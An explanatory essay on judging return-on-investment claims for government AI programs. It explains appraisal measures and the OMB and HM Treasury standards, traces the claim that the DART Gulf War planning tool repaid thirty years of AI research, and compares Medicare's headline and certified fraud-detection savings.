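# How Much Weight Return-on-Investment Claims for Government AI Programs Can Bear

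## What a return-on-investment claim says

A return-on-investment claim is a statement that spending has produced, or will produce, benefits worth some multiple of its cost. Companies and governments use such figures to choose between projects, and governments also use them to defend what they have already bought. Governments now use them in both ways for artificial intelligence (AI), which here means the systems that public agencies run and the research that public money supports. The public mostly sees the figure as a headline claim, meaning the number as it appears in a speech, press release, report summary or textbook, often without the calculation.

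The word "return" can refer to very different things. A benefits agency might announce that its fraud-detection system paid for itself in two years. It would be comparing its own savings with its own costs, and an accountant with access to the ledgers could check most of that. A science minister who tells parliament that every dollar of public AI research returns five is talking about gains to a whole economy over decades, most of which never pass through a government account. Real claims sometimes mix the two, as when officials compared the benefit of one Gulf War planning tool with thirty years of spending on AI research.

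### Five measures from one set of cash flows

Suppose an agency buys an AI system for $10 million, pays $1 million a year to run it for five years, and gets benefits worth $4 million a year. All amounts are adjusted for inflation.

| $ million | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Cost | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
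| Discount factor at 7% | 1.000 | 0.935 | 0.873 | 0.816 | 0.763 | 0.713 | |

The last row accounts for people's preference for a benefit now over the same benefit later. Multiplying a future amount by the discount factor, 1/(1 + r)^t for a discount rate r and a delay of t years, gives its present value. The 7% comes from *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992), the guidance on benefit-cost analysis from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

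| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Return ratio | total benefits ÷ total costs | 20 ÷ 15 = 1.33, or 1.33:1 |
| Payback period | time until cumulative benefits equal cumulative costs | 10 ÷ (4 − 1) = 3.3 years |
| Net present value | sum over all years of (benefit − cost) ÷ (1 + r)^t | 16.4 − 14.1 = $2.3 million |
| Benefit-cost ratio | present value of benefits ÷ present value of costs | 16.4 ÷ 14.1 = 1.16 |
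| Rate of return | the r at which net present value is zero | 15.2% a year |

All five results describe the same system, and a press office could truthfully publish any of them. It could also write "33%", since the net gain of $5 million is a third of the $15 million spent. If it forgot the running costs, it would get a ratio of 2:1.

The payback period leaves out everything that happens after the investment is recovered, so a system that breaks down in year four can have the same payback period as one that runs for twenty years. Ratios leave out scale. A $10,000 script with a ratio of 10:1 has a net benefit of $90,000, far less than that of the system above, whose ratio is only 1.16. That is one reason OMB makes net present value the standard criterion for judging a program.

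Economists who study research tend to report a rate of return, which readers easily mistake for a benefit-cost ratio. A dollar that yields 20 cents a year forever has a 20% rate of return. Discounted at 7%, that stream is worth about $2.90, so the benefit-cost ratio is 2.9. OMB considers the internal rate of return (the full name of the measure in the table) useful extra information, especially when budgets are tight, but generally not an acceptable decision rule. The formula can also have several solutions when gains and losses alternate over the years.

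### Who receives the return

Governments mainly spend money on AI by running systems, funding research, and providing computing capacity.

When an agency runs an AI system, the treasury may gain through lower spending, the agency through staff hours it can use elsewhere, and the public through faster or better decisions. OMB discusses a similar case, an information technology investment that cuts administrative costs and speeds up claims processing. Analysts may discount the government's own savings at the US Treasury's borrowing rate. *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2026) gives the current rate for a five-year project as 1.3% after inflation. The 7% rate applies to benefits to the public, and to the whole project if the analyst cannot divide its costs between government savings and public benefits.

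The invented system's net present value depends on who receives the benefits and how public spending is counted, even when the software and its performance stay the same. If all the benefits are federal savings, the net present value is $4.4 million. If they all go to the public, it is $2.3 million. For investments that cost savings do not justify, OMB also wants a supplementary calculation that counts each dollar of public spending as $1.25, because taxes distort the economy by an estimated 25 cents per dollar raised. On that calculation, the system loses $1.2 million.

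A gain to the treasury is not necessarily a gain to the public. An AI system that helps a tax office collect more fines raises government receipts, but the people who pay the fines lose the same amount. Economists call this a transfer, and it makes society no richer, apart from side effects such as deterrence.

The treasury directly receives only a small share of the gains from AI research. Most go to firms, other researchers and the eventual users of whatever the research makes possible, and they can take decades to arrive, so the estimated return depends heavily on the discount rate. A dollar of benefit thirty years from now counts for 13 cents at the American rate of 7% and for 41 cents at the headline rate of 3% that Britain adopted in 2026. OMB tells analysts to focus on benefits to US citizens and to report effects abroad separately, so an appraisal that follows this guidance would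 leave much of the value of openly published research out of its main result.

Public computing is computing capacity that government pays for and researchers share. The researchers benefit first, because they save what a commercial provider would have charged or can run experiments that were previously out of reach. Everyone else benefits only if the research produces something useful. The return on the computing is therefore largely part of the return on the research, and adding the two together counts the same benefit twice. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the British government's guidance on appraisal, makes a similar point about the signals on a new railway. Signals, track and stations improve transport only when combined, and HM Treasury considers it neither credible nor useful to assign a portion of the railway's benefits to the signals. The same reasoning seems to apply to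 processors.

### Terms that decide what counts

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the program. HM Treasury calls it "business as usual" and warns that it does not mean doing nothing, since an agency without the new system would still have its staff, old software and budget. Outcomes that would have happened anyway are "deadweight" and don't belong in the return.

*Attribution* is the share of a benefit that an analyst credits to one program when several causes produced it. In an example from outside AI, GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, reported $62.5 billion in financial benefits from its work in one year, including $10.1 billion from Congress's decision to reduce the Energy Department's loan authority. Auditors and legislators both contributed to that saving, and if each claimed all of it, the total would be twice the real amount.

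A *cashable saving* lowers actual spending. Freed staff time becomes a cashable saving only when the agency cuts a position, pays less overtime or avoids a hire it would otherwise have made. Until then, the time may still be valuable, but it doesn't free up money for other uses.

The *social return* is the gain to everyone, including firms and people who did not pay for the work. OMB wants programs that affect private citizens to be evaluated by their social return rather than by the gain to the federal budget. A program can have a high social return and still cost the treasury money every year.

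The *average return* is the return per dollar on all spending so far, while the *marginal return* is the return on the next dollar. If a funder has already backed the best proposals, the next dollar goes to a weaker one and the marginal return is lower than the average. If good proposals are going unfunded, the marginal return may be nearly as high as the average. A decision to raise or cut a budget depends on the marginal return, but headline claims nearly always give the average.

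An *output multiplier* is the total economic activity linked to a dollar of spending, including what suppliers and employees go on to spend. It leaves out what the same workers and materials would have produced elsewhere, so it is not a net benefit. Almost any public spending has multiplier effects, whatever its merits, so HM Treasury and OMB tell analysts not to count them as benefits. Multipliers are still common in arguments for research budgets.

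### The official standards in force in 2026

Both governments have recently changed their rules, so the date of an older appraisal matters. In the United States, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) revoked the November 2023 version and restored the 1992 text. The discount rate for public investments is therefore 7% again. Vought states in the covering memo for 2026 that the much lower rates in OMB's annual table do not apply to these investments.

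In Britain, HM Treasury published a much shorter Green Book in February 2026. It changed the approach to discounting on 28 October, the latest revision listed on the publication page, HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013). The headline rate fell from 3.5% to 3%. HM Treasury's *PM puts communities first in government investment rules shake up* (2026) describes the cut as a way to place greater value on long-term benefits. Ministers will review the rate every five years, according to the University of York (2026), whose economist Mark Freeman co-led the academic review behind the change.

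Under both standards, analysts must compare the program with what would happen without it, count costs and benefits to society over the program's life, discount them, and test how far the result depends on the main assumptions. HM Treasury also asks for "switching values", the points at which a changed assumption would make an option poor value. At a 7% discount rate, a fall of only 14% in benefits would reduce the invented system's net present value to zero. The system is therefore a net loss if more than about a seventh of its benefits would have come without it.

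HM Treasury and OMB differ on some points that can change the answer. HM Treasury requires an explicit correction for optimism bias, the tendency of planners to underestimate costs and delays and to overestimate benefits. OMB only asks analysts to consider whether past experience suggests that their estimates are too hopeful. HM Treasury generally leaves out the economic cost of raising taxes, because ministers set departmental budgets beforehand, while OMB wants the extra 25% shown. Before any correction for optimism, the invented system is worth $3.7 million at the British rate. If its benefits go to the public, it loses $1.2 million under the supplementary American calculation.

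The British government has also become warier of the benefit-cost ratio. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* rejects "arbitrary" thresholds for the ratio and denies that a ratio below one is automatically poor value for money, since some benefits have no price. In Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*, a former Treasury official welcomed the change, arguing that the ratio had come to dominate decisions about public investment. The change seems right for decisions, where officials can weigh the ratio against the other evidence, but a headline claim usually consists of the ratio alone.

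The standards also have limited scope. British departments must follow the Green Book when they develop proposals for significant spending. Federal agencies must follow Circular A-94 when they send OMB analyses in support of legislation or budget programs. The circular is only suggested for internal planning, and grant recipients do not have to follow it. Neither document covers what an agency puts in a press release.

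Both standards also apply to decisions that are still open. OMB tells analysts to ignore sunk costs and benefits already realized, except as evidence about the future. A payback claim is a claim that benefits have already equalled or exceeded the money spent. It therefore differs in kind from the result of an official appraisal, and it could be true of a program that deserves no further money.

### The order of checks

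Readers can test a headline claim with less effort by doing the checks in a fixed order, because each check determines what to examine next.

1. **Source.** Find the document in which the figure first appeared, and see who calculated it and from what. If there is no calculation, the remaining checks have nothing to work on.
2. **Counterfactual.** Establish what would have happened without the program, and which other causes had a part in the result. This comes before any question of money, since there is no point in pricing an outcome that would have occurred anyway.
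3. **Value of the benefit.** See how the claimant turned the extra outcome into dollars, and whether those dollars are cashable savings, freed time, avoided risk or gains to the public.
4. **Cost.** Compare the benefit with the full cost: all the spending needed to get it over the system's life, plus the harm that the system's errors cause. Then recalculate the ratio.
5. **Selection.** Ask how this program came to be the one in the headline. If a funder backed twenty projects of equal size and reports the one that returned 10:1, while the other nineteen returned nothing, the ratio is accurate and the funder has still lost half its money.

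## Tracing a claim to its source: the Gulf War planning tool said to have repaid 30 years of AI research

One of the best-known payback claims in AI is that a single planning program from the Gulf War repaid 30 years of AI research spending by DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency (for some years called ARPA). The US military used the program, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), in 1990 and 1991 to plan the movement of troops and supplies to Saudi Arabia. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) recounts that DARPA provided most of the country's support for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s, so the claim covers most of what the American public had spent on the field.

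One can trace such a figure by starting from a recent version and following the citations back. DART's entry in an online encyclopedia dates the payback to 1995 and cites two magazine articles. One of them, Sara Reese Hedberg's "DART: Revolutionizing Logistics Planning" (2002), credits the claim to Victor Reis, a director of DARPA, and gives the payback period as only "a few months". Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the claim to DARPA itself. *Smart Planning* (Tate, 1996), the introduction to a volume of military planning research, contains an older version and cites the US Department of Commerce's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* (August 1994). That report is the oldest of the five versions, and it gives no source for the claim beyond the word "reportedly".

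| Version | What DART repaid | When | Authority given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, 1994 | DARPA's AI research over 30 years | not stated | "reportedly" |
| Tate, 1996 | all US government AI research over 30 years | during the Gulf campaign | the Commerce report |
| Hedberg, 2002 | 30 years of AI research | "a few months" | Victor Reis |
| Russell and Norvig | DARPA's AI research over 30 years | not stated | DARPA |
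| Online encyclopedia | DARPA's AI research over 30 years | by 1995 | Hedberg and a 2004 article |

Tate dropped the word "reportedly" and replaced DARPA's spending with the whole government's. The second change matters because federal spending on AI research in the mid-1980s was about 40% higher than DARPA's alone. The payback dates also differ. A payback within months has to come from the war itself, while a payback by 1995 could include several years of peacetime use.

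The five versions may all go back to one person, so they may offer less support than their number suggests. Reis could easily be the unnamed source behind the Commerce Department's "reportedly", although nothing in the Commerce text confirms it. He would have known the program well, but he also directed the agency that paid for it.

### The report behind the claim

Congress had asked the Defense and Commerce departments to assess technologies that mattered to both weapons and American industry. For AI, a Commerce office surveyed companies and universities and consulted experts. In a passage on military uses, the Commerce Department credits DART with solving the "logistical nightmare" of moving American forces to the desert. The payback sentence follows, but it gives no figure for the saving or the research spending and doesn't name whoever reported the result.

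The claim about DART is by far the largest in the text and the least detailed. The department was more specific about other systems. It said a tool for loading military aircraft had cut the time needed to draw up or change a load plan from about a week to about an hour, and a program that sorted news wires for Reuters had saved an estimated $1.25 million or more in a recent year.

Other passages make the claim harder to believe. The department wrote twice that the best AI systems save their owners "millions of dollars a year", whereas DART would have had to save hundreds of millions. It also found that data on the government's own use of AI were incomplete and that no system existed for collecting them. Its last conclusion was that statistical tracking of AI was inadequate for making informed policy. Without better data, the department was probably repeating something it had heard.

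The department argued that cuts in defense spending were endangering American AI. It estimated that the federal government had sponsored about $150 million of AI research a year between 1989 and 1994, three-quarters of the national total, and that about $125 million of that came from the Defense Department. Defense budgets were falling, and basic research was losing ground to projects with quicker results. The department warned that other agencies and private companies would not make up the difference, while Japan and Western Europe were catching up. The claim that one tool had repaid 30 years of research in a single war suited this argument very well.

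The survey's respondents also had a stake in the answer. Universities got about 80% of their research funding from the federal government and AI companies got about 75%, and both groups told the department that public funding should continue. They may have been right, and the report has better evidence for their view than DART, such as the losses of four publicly traded AI vendors, which totaled $106 million on revenues of $473 million between 1988 and 1993. Firms losing that much were not going to pay for long-term research. The payback claim adds little to this evidence because it concerns past spending, and Congress was deciding whether to spend more.

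No calculation supporting the claim has turned up. The Commerce text and Tate's introduction contain none, and the contractor that helped build DART gives no dollar saving in its account of the tool's wartime use. The claim therefore fails the first of the checks set out earlier. Even so, enough is known about DART, the research budget and the cost of the war to estimate how large the saving would have to be for the claim to be true.

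### What DART did

The contractor was BBN Systems and Technologies, a Massachusetts research company. BBN's *The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997), the final report on a related contract, includes a short history of DART. DARPA and the Air Force's Rome Laboratory began a research program on military planning in January 1990, and BBN and two other companies, ISX and Ascent Technologies, started work on DART soon afterwards as a quick demonstration. They showed their ideas to the US Transportation Command, which plans the movement of American forces between continents, on July 25 and on August 3, the day after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The first DART software was installed at the command between August 13 and 17. Shortly after that, the developers shifted the project to supporting the deployment, Operation Desert Shield, and intense development continued through the fall and winter. According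 to BBN, planners used DART successfully for "portions of this operation".

The Commerce Department described considerably more than that. It said the military developed DART to schedule the transport of all American personnel and materials from Europe to Saudi Arabia.

*Using Spoken Language to Facilitate Military Transportation Planning* (1991), by Bates, Ellard and two colleagues, all at BBN, described how the tool worked at the time. A military transport plan was a large database, with perhaps thousands of records listing every unit and cargo to be moved. Each movement had three legs: from the unit's base to a port or airfield, then to another near the destination, and then to the final position. Every record had dates, such as when a unit would be ready to load and when it had to arrive. Staff usually prepared these plans in advance for imagined wars. In a crisis, a planner looked for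 the closest existing plan and changed it to fit.

DART helped planners change and check their plans. A planner pulled out the relevant movements, which appeared in a kind of spreadsheet with colored bars showing how many days each leg would take and whether it went by land or sea. DART had one editor for changing the units and their routes, another for changing the number of ships and aircraft and the days they were available, and a third for grouping nearby ports to simplify the calculation. The planner then ran a simulation called RAPIDSIM and checked the output to see whether the plan met its objectives. If it didn't, the planner adjusted the plan and ran the simulation again.

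These accounts contain only one measured benefit. Bates and colleagues reported that the workstation environment installed for DART "has been credited with" cutting routine plan analysis from three days to one. Their source was a personal communication from Edward Walker, who later co-wrote a book chapter about DART. BBN repeated the figure six years later in nearly the same words, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence, and it comes from people close to the project. The figure is believable, because replacing a slow batch process with an interactive screen usually produces gains of that size. But it measures how long planners took to analyze a plan, which has no direct bearing on what the ships and aircraft cost.

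### How much of DART was AI

DART can repay AI research only if its benefits come from that research. Bates and colleagues wrote that "the heart of the system is a relational database", and the other parts they listed were editors, displays, the simulation and a means of examining its results. In their description, the planner makes the changes and the computer shows their consequences. They mention no component that writes a plan by itself.

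BBN's history also supports this. The program first demonstrated software that generated plans automatically in early 1992, after the war, when the developers showed the military a different system, SOCAP. In the last two months of 1990, BBN and Carnegie Mellon University built a simulator in LISP, a programming language that came out of AI research, but it served as a research tool. The version of DART in military use ran RAPIDSIM. Speech understanding, the AI technology that Bates and colleagues wanted to add, had only an initial interface when they wrote.

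Tate disagreed, describing DART as a result of advanced planning technologies and representations from the research community. He was introducing that community's papers, and his employer, the University of Edinburgh, took part in the program. But he knew the technology, and the 1991 description is only four pages long and mostly covers speech, so it may well omit planning techniques behind the user interface.

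AI could also be credited more broadly, because ideas from the field often end up in ordinary software that nobody calls AI. The National Research Council traced automatic memory management and some of the thinking behind object-oriented programming to work on LISP. The Commerce Department went much further and credited AI research with windows, spreadsheets and e-mail. On such a generous definition, DART's displays might count as a product of AI research. But other fields would still deserve credit for the database, the simulation and the workstations, so AI would account for only a share of whatever DART saved, while the payback claim attributes all of the savings to AI.

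### How large the saving would have to be

The National Research Council published figures for AI funding by agency for 1984 to 1988. DARPA's funding rose from $78 million in 1984 to $187 million in 1988 and totaled $735 million over the five years, with $177 million for basic research and $559 million for applied research. About $435 million of the total went to Strategic Computing, a large applied program that DARPA announced in 1983. The council cautioned that such budget categories are somewhat arbitrary. Excluding Strategic Computing would leave about $300 million, but the claim covers all of DARPA's AI research.

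The $735 million covers only five of the 30 years, but those years were expensive. In the 1960s, the big computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, and DARPA's speech program of the early 1970s cost $3 million a year. Before adjusting for inflation, the years from 1984 on probably account for most of the 30-year total, so $735 million is a fairly useful minimum.

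The other side of the comparison is the war's incremental cost, meaning costs that would not have arisen without the operation. This excludes the regular pay of soldiers who would have been on the payroll anyway. Conahan (1991), in *Cost of Operation Desert Shield and Desert Storm and Allied Contributions*, told Congress that OMB had reported $31.6 billion through February 1991.

Transport was a much smaller item. GAO's *Operation Desert Shield/Storm* (1991) lists the Defense Department's estimate of the funding required, $2.4 billion for airlift and $5.2 billion for sealift. That estimate was a forecast and left out the first two months. Johnson's *Cost Estimates for Operation Desert Shield/Desert Storm* (1991) reprints a later OMB report of the costs reported from August 1990 through July 1991. Airlift cost $2.75 billion and sealift $3.75 billion, including much of the journey home. The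 table uses the total of these reported costs, $6.5 billion.

| Spending to be repaid | $ million | Share of transport bill ($6.5 billion) | Share of incremental cost to February 1991 ($31.6 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA AI research, 1984–88 | 735 | 11.3% | 2.3% |
| The same, plus Defense Department AI research in 1989–90 | 985 | 15.2% | 3.1% |
| All federal AI research, 1984–88 (Tate's version) | 1,046 | 16.1% | 3.3% |

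The second row adds the Commerce Department's figure of $125 million a year, which covers the whole Defense Department. That figure may rest on a narrower definition of AI research, since the council's figure for 1988 is $229 million. Reading "the last 30 years" literally, as the 30 years before the 1994 report, would add about $500 million more and raise the required saving to more than a fifth of the transport bill.

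The saving would be 2.3% of the operation's cost, but much of that cost was for things like munitions and reservists' pay, which a transport-planning tool could hardly reduce. The saving as a share of transport costs, 11.3%, is more relevant, but even that understates how much DART would have had to save on the movements it helped plan. About $650 million of the transport costs fell in August and September 1990, before most of the development work. The rest includes movements that DART had no part in planning, since BBN claims only that it was used for portions of the operation. If planners used DART for half of the remaining transport by value, it would have had to make those movements a quarter cheaper.

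The comparison also treats a dollar spent in 1984 as equal to a dollar saved in 1991. At OMB's 7% rate, DARPA's spending in those five years was equivalent to about $1 billion in 1991, even before adjusting for inflation. DART would therefore have had to save over 15% of the transport bill to repay five years of research.

Nearly all of the $735 million in savings would have to come from making fewer voyages and flights, or from sending cargo by sea instead of by air, because the planners' own time was worth too little. Even on the generous assumption that each plan analysis occupied ten people at $1,000 a day each, saving two days would be worth $20,000, and the command would have had to analyze nearly 37,000 plans to save that much. Good planning can reduce transport costs somewhat, but the command still has to move the troops and tanks.

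The claim can also be checked against the number of flights. According to *Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift*, a typical mission to the Gulf cost $280,000, and the Air Force had flown more than 25,000 missions by August 7, 1991. At that price, DART would have had to make about 2,600 missions unnecessary to repay the research. The price seems high, since 25,000 such missions would cost $7 billion, more than twice the airlift bill in OMB's accounts. Dividing OMB's figure by the number of missions gives about $110,000 each, and at that price DART would have had to eliminate about 6,700 missions, more than a quarter of those flown. The article is also about a different automated system, which scheduled the airlift's aircraft and crews, so any gain from better use of aircraft would have to be divided between the two.

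The Defense Department's accounts could not have shown a saving from DART. GAO found that the department's financial systems could not reliably determine the operation's costs. One command had put about $1 billion of its $1.5 billion in expenses under "Special Activities", and its budget officials could not break the amount down. Transport charges were especially doubtful. The Air Force's airlift command kept billing the other services at its regular rates after it had recovered its fixed costs for the year, and while other countries were giving it free fuel. Measuring DART's saving would have required a separate estimate of what the operation would have cost without it.

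It isn't clear that the US Treasury would have received the savings. Allied governments had pledged $48.3 billion in cash, slightly more than the operation's $47.5 billion funding requirement. A cheaper deployment would mainly have left more allied money in the account. Taxpayers would have gained if Congress had then used the surplus to reimburse the Treasury, which GAO recommended as one possibility.

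### Benefits that no ledger shows

A defender of the claim can reply that this reasoning overlooks the purpose of a military planning tool, which is to get forces into position sooner and help commanders see which plans will fail before they try them. Arriving a week earlier might deter an attack or save lives, and transport accounts would record neither benefit. Reis may have had this kind of value in mind, and as director of DARPA he was in a reasonable position to judge it.

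The operation's incremental cost averaged about $149 million a day from August through February. If DART had helped end the war five days sooner, and each of those days would have cost the average amount, it would have repaid DARPA's AI spending for 1984 to 1988 even if it had saved no flights. Ten days would have covered the longer period up to 1994. This argument is much the best case for the claim, and it shows that the claim is far from absurd.

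There is no evidence that DART changed any date in the deployment. Speed probably mattered most in August 1990, when few American troops were in Saudi Arabia, but the developers were only then installing the first version. GAO's *Desert Shield/Storm* (1993), a review of the airlift, found that the long build-up between August and January largely made up for the airlift's difficulties. Planners with five months can absorb a two-day delay in analyzing a plan. The same tool might have been worth far more in a war that began with less warning.

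Savings after the war would count too. Bates and colleagues reported in 1991 that DART was in use at Scott Air Force Base, the Transportation Command's headquarters in Illinois, and at other sites worldwide. The encyclopedia's date of 1995 leaves four years for benefits to build up. They might have been considerable, but neither the 1994 report nor BBN's later history gives a figure for them.

The claim is better than most return figures in one respect, because it compares a single success with the cost of the whole research effort, including everything that failed. The saving therefore has to be very large. DART would have had to save much less to repay its own research program, which Tate put at about $66 million from 1989 to 1998. A saving of 1% on the wartime transport bill would have covered that. DART may well have saved that much, though nobody seems to have measured it.

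## Asking what would have happened anyway: savings from fraud detection

Some of the largest savings that governments claim for AI come from fraud detection. Unlike the DART claim, these figures often come with a published calculation, so a reader can then ask what would have happened without the system.

The totals are large partly because "savings" can cover different kinds of money. Suppose a system flags a clinic that billed a public insurer $1 million last year. Investigators decide that $600,000 of this was improper and demand it back. The clinic repays $100,000 and closes, and the insurer estimates that it would have billed another $1 million next year. A press office could add the $600,000 to the $1 million and announce $1.6 million "identified or prevented", although the insurer has received only $100,000. Another $500,000 is a debt that nobody will pay, and the $1 million is a forecast,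 part of which would have paid for treatment that patients will now get from another clinic.

To get from the money flagged to the net saving, an analyst has to subtract payments that turn out to be proper, debts the agency will never collect, and spending that will return through other providers. The analyst also has to subtract fraud that complaints or ordinary audits would have caught, and the cost of the system and the investigations. The analyst should then add any fraud that the system deters. A full accounting should also include the harm to people wrongly accused.

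### Medicare's Fraud Prevention System

The best-documented example is the Fraud Prevention System of Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older and disabled people. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, launched the system on June 30, 2011. It applies statistical models to every traditional Medicare claim before payment to find suspicious patterns, such as one provider billing for an implausible number of services in a day. Contractors then investigate the providers it ranks as risky by visiting their offices, interviewing patients and reading medical records. Their findings can lead to a blocked payment, a demand for repayment, a referral to law enforcement or the loss of the provider's right to bill Medicare.

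Congress required the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), the department's independent auditor, to certify the savings and return for each of the first three years. Few government AI systems have been checked this way.

| Period | Claimed savings | Cost | Claimed ratio | Certified savings | Certified ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2011 to June 2012 | $115.4 million | $34.7 million | 3.3:1 | none | none |
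| October 2012 to September 2013 | $210.7 million | $40.5 million | 5.2:1 | $54.2 million | 1.34:1 |
| January to December 2014 | $454.0 million | $46.9 million | 9.7:1 | $133.2 million | 2.84:1 |

The first year's claim comes from CMS's *Report to Congress Fraud Prevention System First Implementation Year* (2012). More than half of the claimed savings, $68.2 million, was the estimated value of cases that contractors had referred to law enforcement. CMS could not yet track how much money came back from such cases. It also assumed that providers who lost their billing rights would otherwise have kept billing as before for 12 months, and it counted all of those bills as savings. In *The Department of Health and Human Services Has Implemented Predictive Analytics Technologies*, HHS OIG found invalid assumptions and inconsistent data and could not determine whether the savings were accurate.

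CMS responded by developing "adjustment factors", which estimate how much of the flagged money Medicare will recover or avoid paying. It called the total before adjustment "identified savings" and the total afterwards "adjusted savings". CMS's *Report to Congress Fraud Prevention System Second Implementation Year* (2014) explains how it built each factor. For law enforcement referrals, it found that 11.8% of cases ended in a guilty verdict, a guilty plea or a plea of no contest, and that courts in those cases ordered repayment of 49.7% of the estimated value. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 5.9%. If CMS had applied that factor to first-year referrals and changed nothing else, the ratio for that year would have fallen from 3.3:1 to about 1.5:1.

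HHS OIG's *The Fraud Prevention System Increased Recovery and Prevention of Improper Medicare Payments* (2015) gives the effect of the factors in the third year:

| Action | Identified savings ($ million) | Share kept | Certified savings ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals to law enforcement | 142.3 | 6% | 8.4 |
| Demands for repayment | 134.8 | 15% | 20.8 |
| Loss of billing rights | 135.6 | 55% | 75.2 |
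| Claims denied, automatically or after review | 31.5 | 61% | 19.4 |
| Payments held during an investigation | 9.8 | 96% | 9.5 |
| Total | 454.0 | 29% | 133.2 |

Referrals and repayment demands made up 61% of the identified savings but only 22% of the certified savings. Both concern money that Medicare has already paid out. Serious fraudsters tend to hide or spend that money, so recovering it is much harder than stopping a payment before it goes out.

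HHS OIG's *The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Could Improve Its Processes* (2019) describes a contractor that looked at $970,000 in payments to one provider, applied a 65% error rate from an earlier limited review, and referred a case worth about $630,000 to law enforcement, which declined it. The contractor then examined the payments more closely and found about $4,000 in overpayments, but CMS had already counted the full $630,000. CMS also counted $1.8 million from a provider who had stopped receiving Medicare payments, and the collecting contractor recovered none of it.

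The adjustment for lost billing rights is the most interesting because CMS tried to estimate what Medicare would have spent without the ban. If a banned provider's patients went on to get similar services elsewhere, CMS treated the original services as legitimate, since Medicare would have paid for them anyway. It therefore counted 24% of the projected savings for home health agencies and 52% for doctors and other providers under Part B, the part of Medicare that covers outpatient care. CMS considered this conservative because some patients may have needed real treatment from a new provider after the old one had billed for services it never delivered.

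### How a ratio of 2.84 became "10 to 1"

HHS OIG certified both totals in the second and third years, meaning that it found each to be a reasonable estimate of what it described. CMS could therefore truthfully call the $454 million certified. But HHS OIG also wrote that identified savings do not represent "a true return on investment", because Medicare recovers or avoids only part of them.

The press release, CMS (2015), nevertheless announced "a 10 to 1 return on investment" for 2014, along with $820 million identified or prevented over three years. The three annual totals add up to only $780 million. The other $40 million is almost certainly the $39.4 million from the second year that HHS OIG had refused to certify because the contractors' records did not show that the system had contributed to those savings.

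A later fact sheet, CMS (2016), went further, describing the $820 million as certified and applying the ratio of more than 10:1 to all three years. The costs for those years were $122.1 million, so even the full $820 million gives a ratio of only 6.7:1. Dividing the certified savings for the second and third years, $187.4 million, by the costs of all three years gives about 1.5:1. That calculation is somewhat harsh because it counts the first year's savings as zero, but a reader of the fact sheet would not expect a ratio that low.

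The duty to certify ended after the third year, and CMS stopped publishing adjusted savings. *Fraud Prevention System Return on Investment Fourth Implementation Year* reported savings of $654.8 million for 2015 and noted that the HHS inspector general had certified CMS's method. CMS later told Congress that the system had returned $11 per dollar spent in fiscal 2015 and $6.30 in fiscal 2016. The inspector general objected that using identified savings alone overstated the return.

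### Savings that would have come without the system

The certified ratio of 2.84:1 is far better evidence than the headline claim, but it doesn't measure the savings the system caused. The adjustment factors mostly estimate how much of the flagged money Medicare will keep, and don't account for how much of it investigators would have found by other means.

The auditors did remove some savings that clearly should not have been credited to the system. Contractors had reported $586 million in identified savings for 2014, $132 million more than HHS OIG accepted. In one case, a contractor had opened an investigation after its own data analysis and was already taking action against the provider when an analyst noticed a lead from the system and added it to the file. The contractor then credited the system with the entire $981,000.

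But when a lead did help an existing investigation, the auditors credited the system with all of the savings. In one case, investigators had already identified several providers when the system pointed to two more, and the auditors counted the whole $16 million of identified savings in the system's total. They said they could not divide the amount between the sources. CMS similarly argued that asking investigators to assign a share of each case to each piece of information would be subjective and would disrupt their work. Both are probably right about individual cases, which is a good reason to estimate the effect across many cases instead.

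Of the $133.2 million certified for 2014, $47.4 million came from cases in which the system only contributed to an existing investigation. Excluding those cases lowers the ratio to about 1.8:1. But leaving them out is too strict, because some of those investigations might have failed or taken much longer without the system's help. Even counting only the cases the system started can be too generous, since someone might have reported the same provider a month later.

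A contractor that follows up a lead from the system also has less time for other cases, which can be valuable. In the system's second year, CMS's field office in Miami developed its own way of finding suspicious home health agencies and revoked the billing rights of 58. CMS put the identified savings at more than $290 million, well above the $210.7 million it claimed for the Fraud Prevention System nationwide in the same year. The contractors had plenty of other work. Leads from the system accounted for only one in five of their new investigations in fiscal 2015 and 2016, according to Route Fifty's *CMS fraud prevention system stops billions in improper payments* (2017), a news article about a GAO review.

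In 2014, its third year, the system broke even if at least 35% of the certified savings would not have happened without it ($46.9 million divided by $133.2 million). That seems quite likely. In the second year, the required share was 75%, and it is much more doubtful that the system reached it. So the system probably paid for itself in 2014, though by how much is unknown.

### The case for deterrence

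CMS's main reply is that the certified figure leaves out deterrence, which is much of the system's purpose. If providers know that software checks every claim, some of them will never attempt fraud, which CMS calls the "sentinel effect". CMS gave this effect no dollar value because it could not separate the system's influence from that of its other efforts against fraud.

It did find changes consistent with the theory. Providers billed much less after CMS suspended their payments or began reviewing their claims, and payments for home health care and medical equipment in Florida fell sharply. But federal investigators and prosecutors were also running a joint campaign in Florida, and in July 2013 CMS stopped enrolling new home health agencies in the Miami area. The system may have contributed to the decline, but nobody knows how much.

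Deterrence could easily be large enough to make up the gap between identified and certified savings, which was $321 million in 2014. Traditional Medicare paid out well over $300 billion a year, so if the system had discouraged fraud worth just 0.1% of that spending, its true return would have been about as high as the headline claim. But a 0.1% change would be far too small to detect in Medicare's total spending, which moves by much more than that every year for other reasons.

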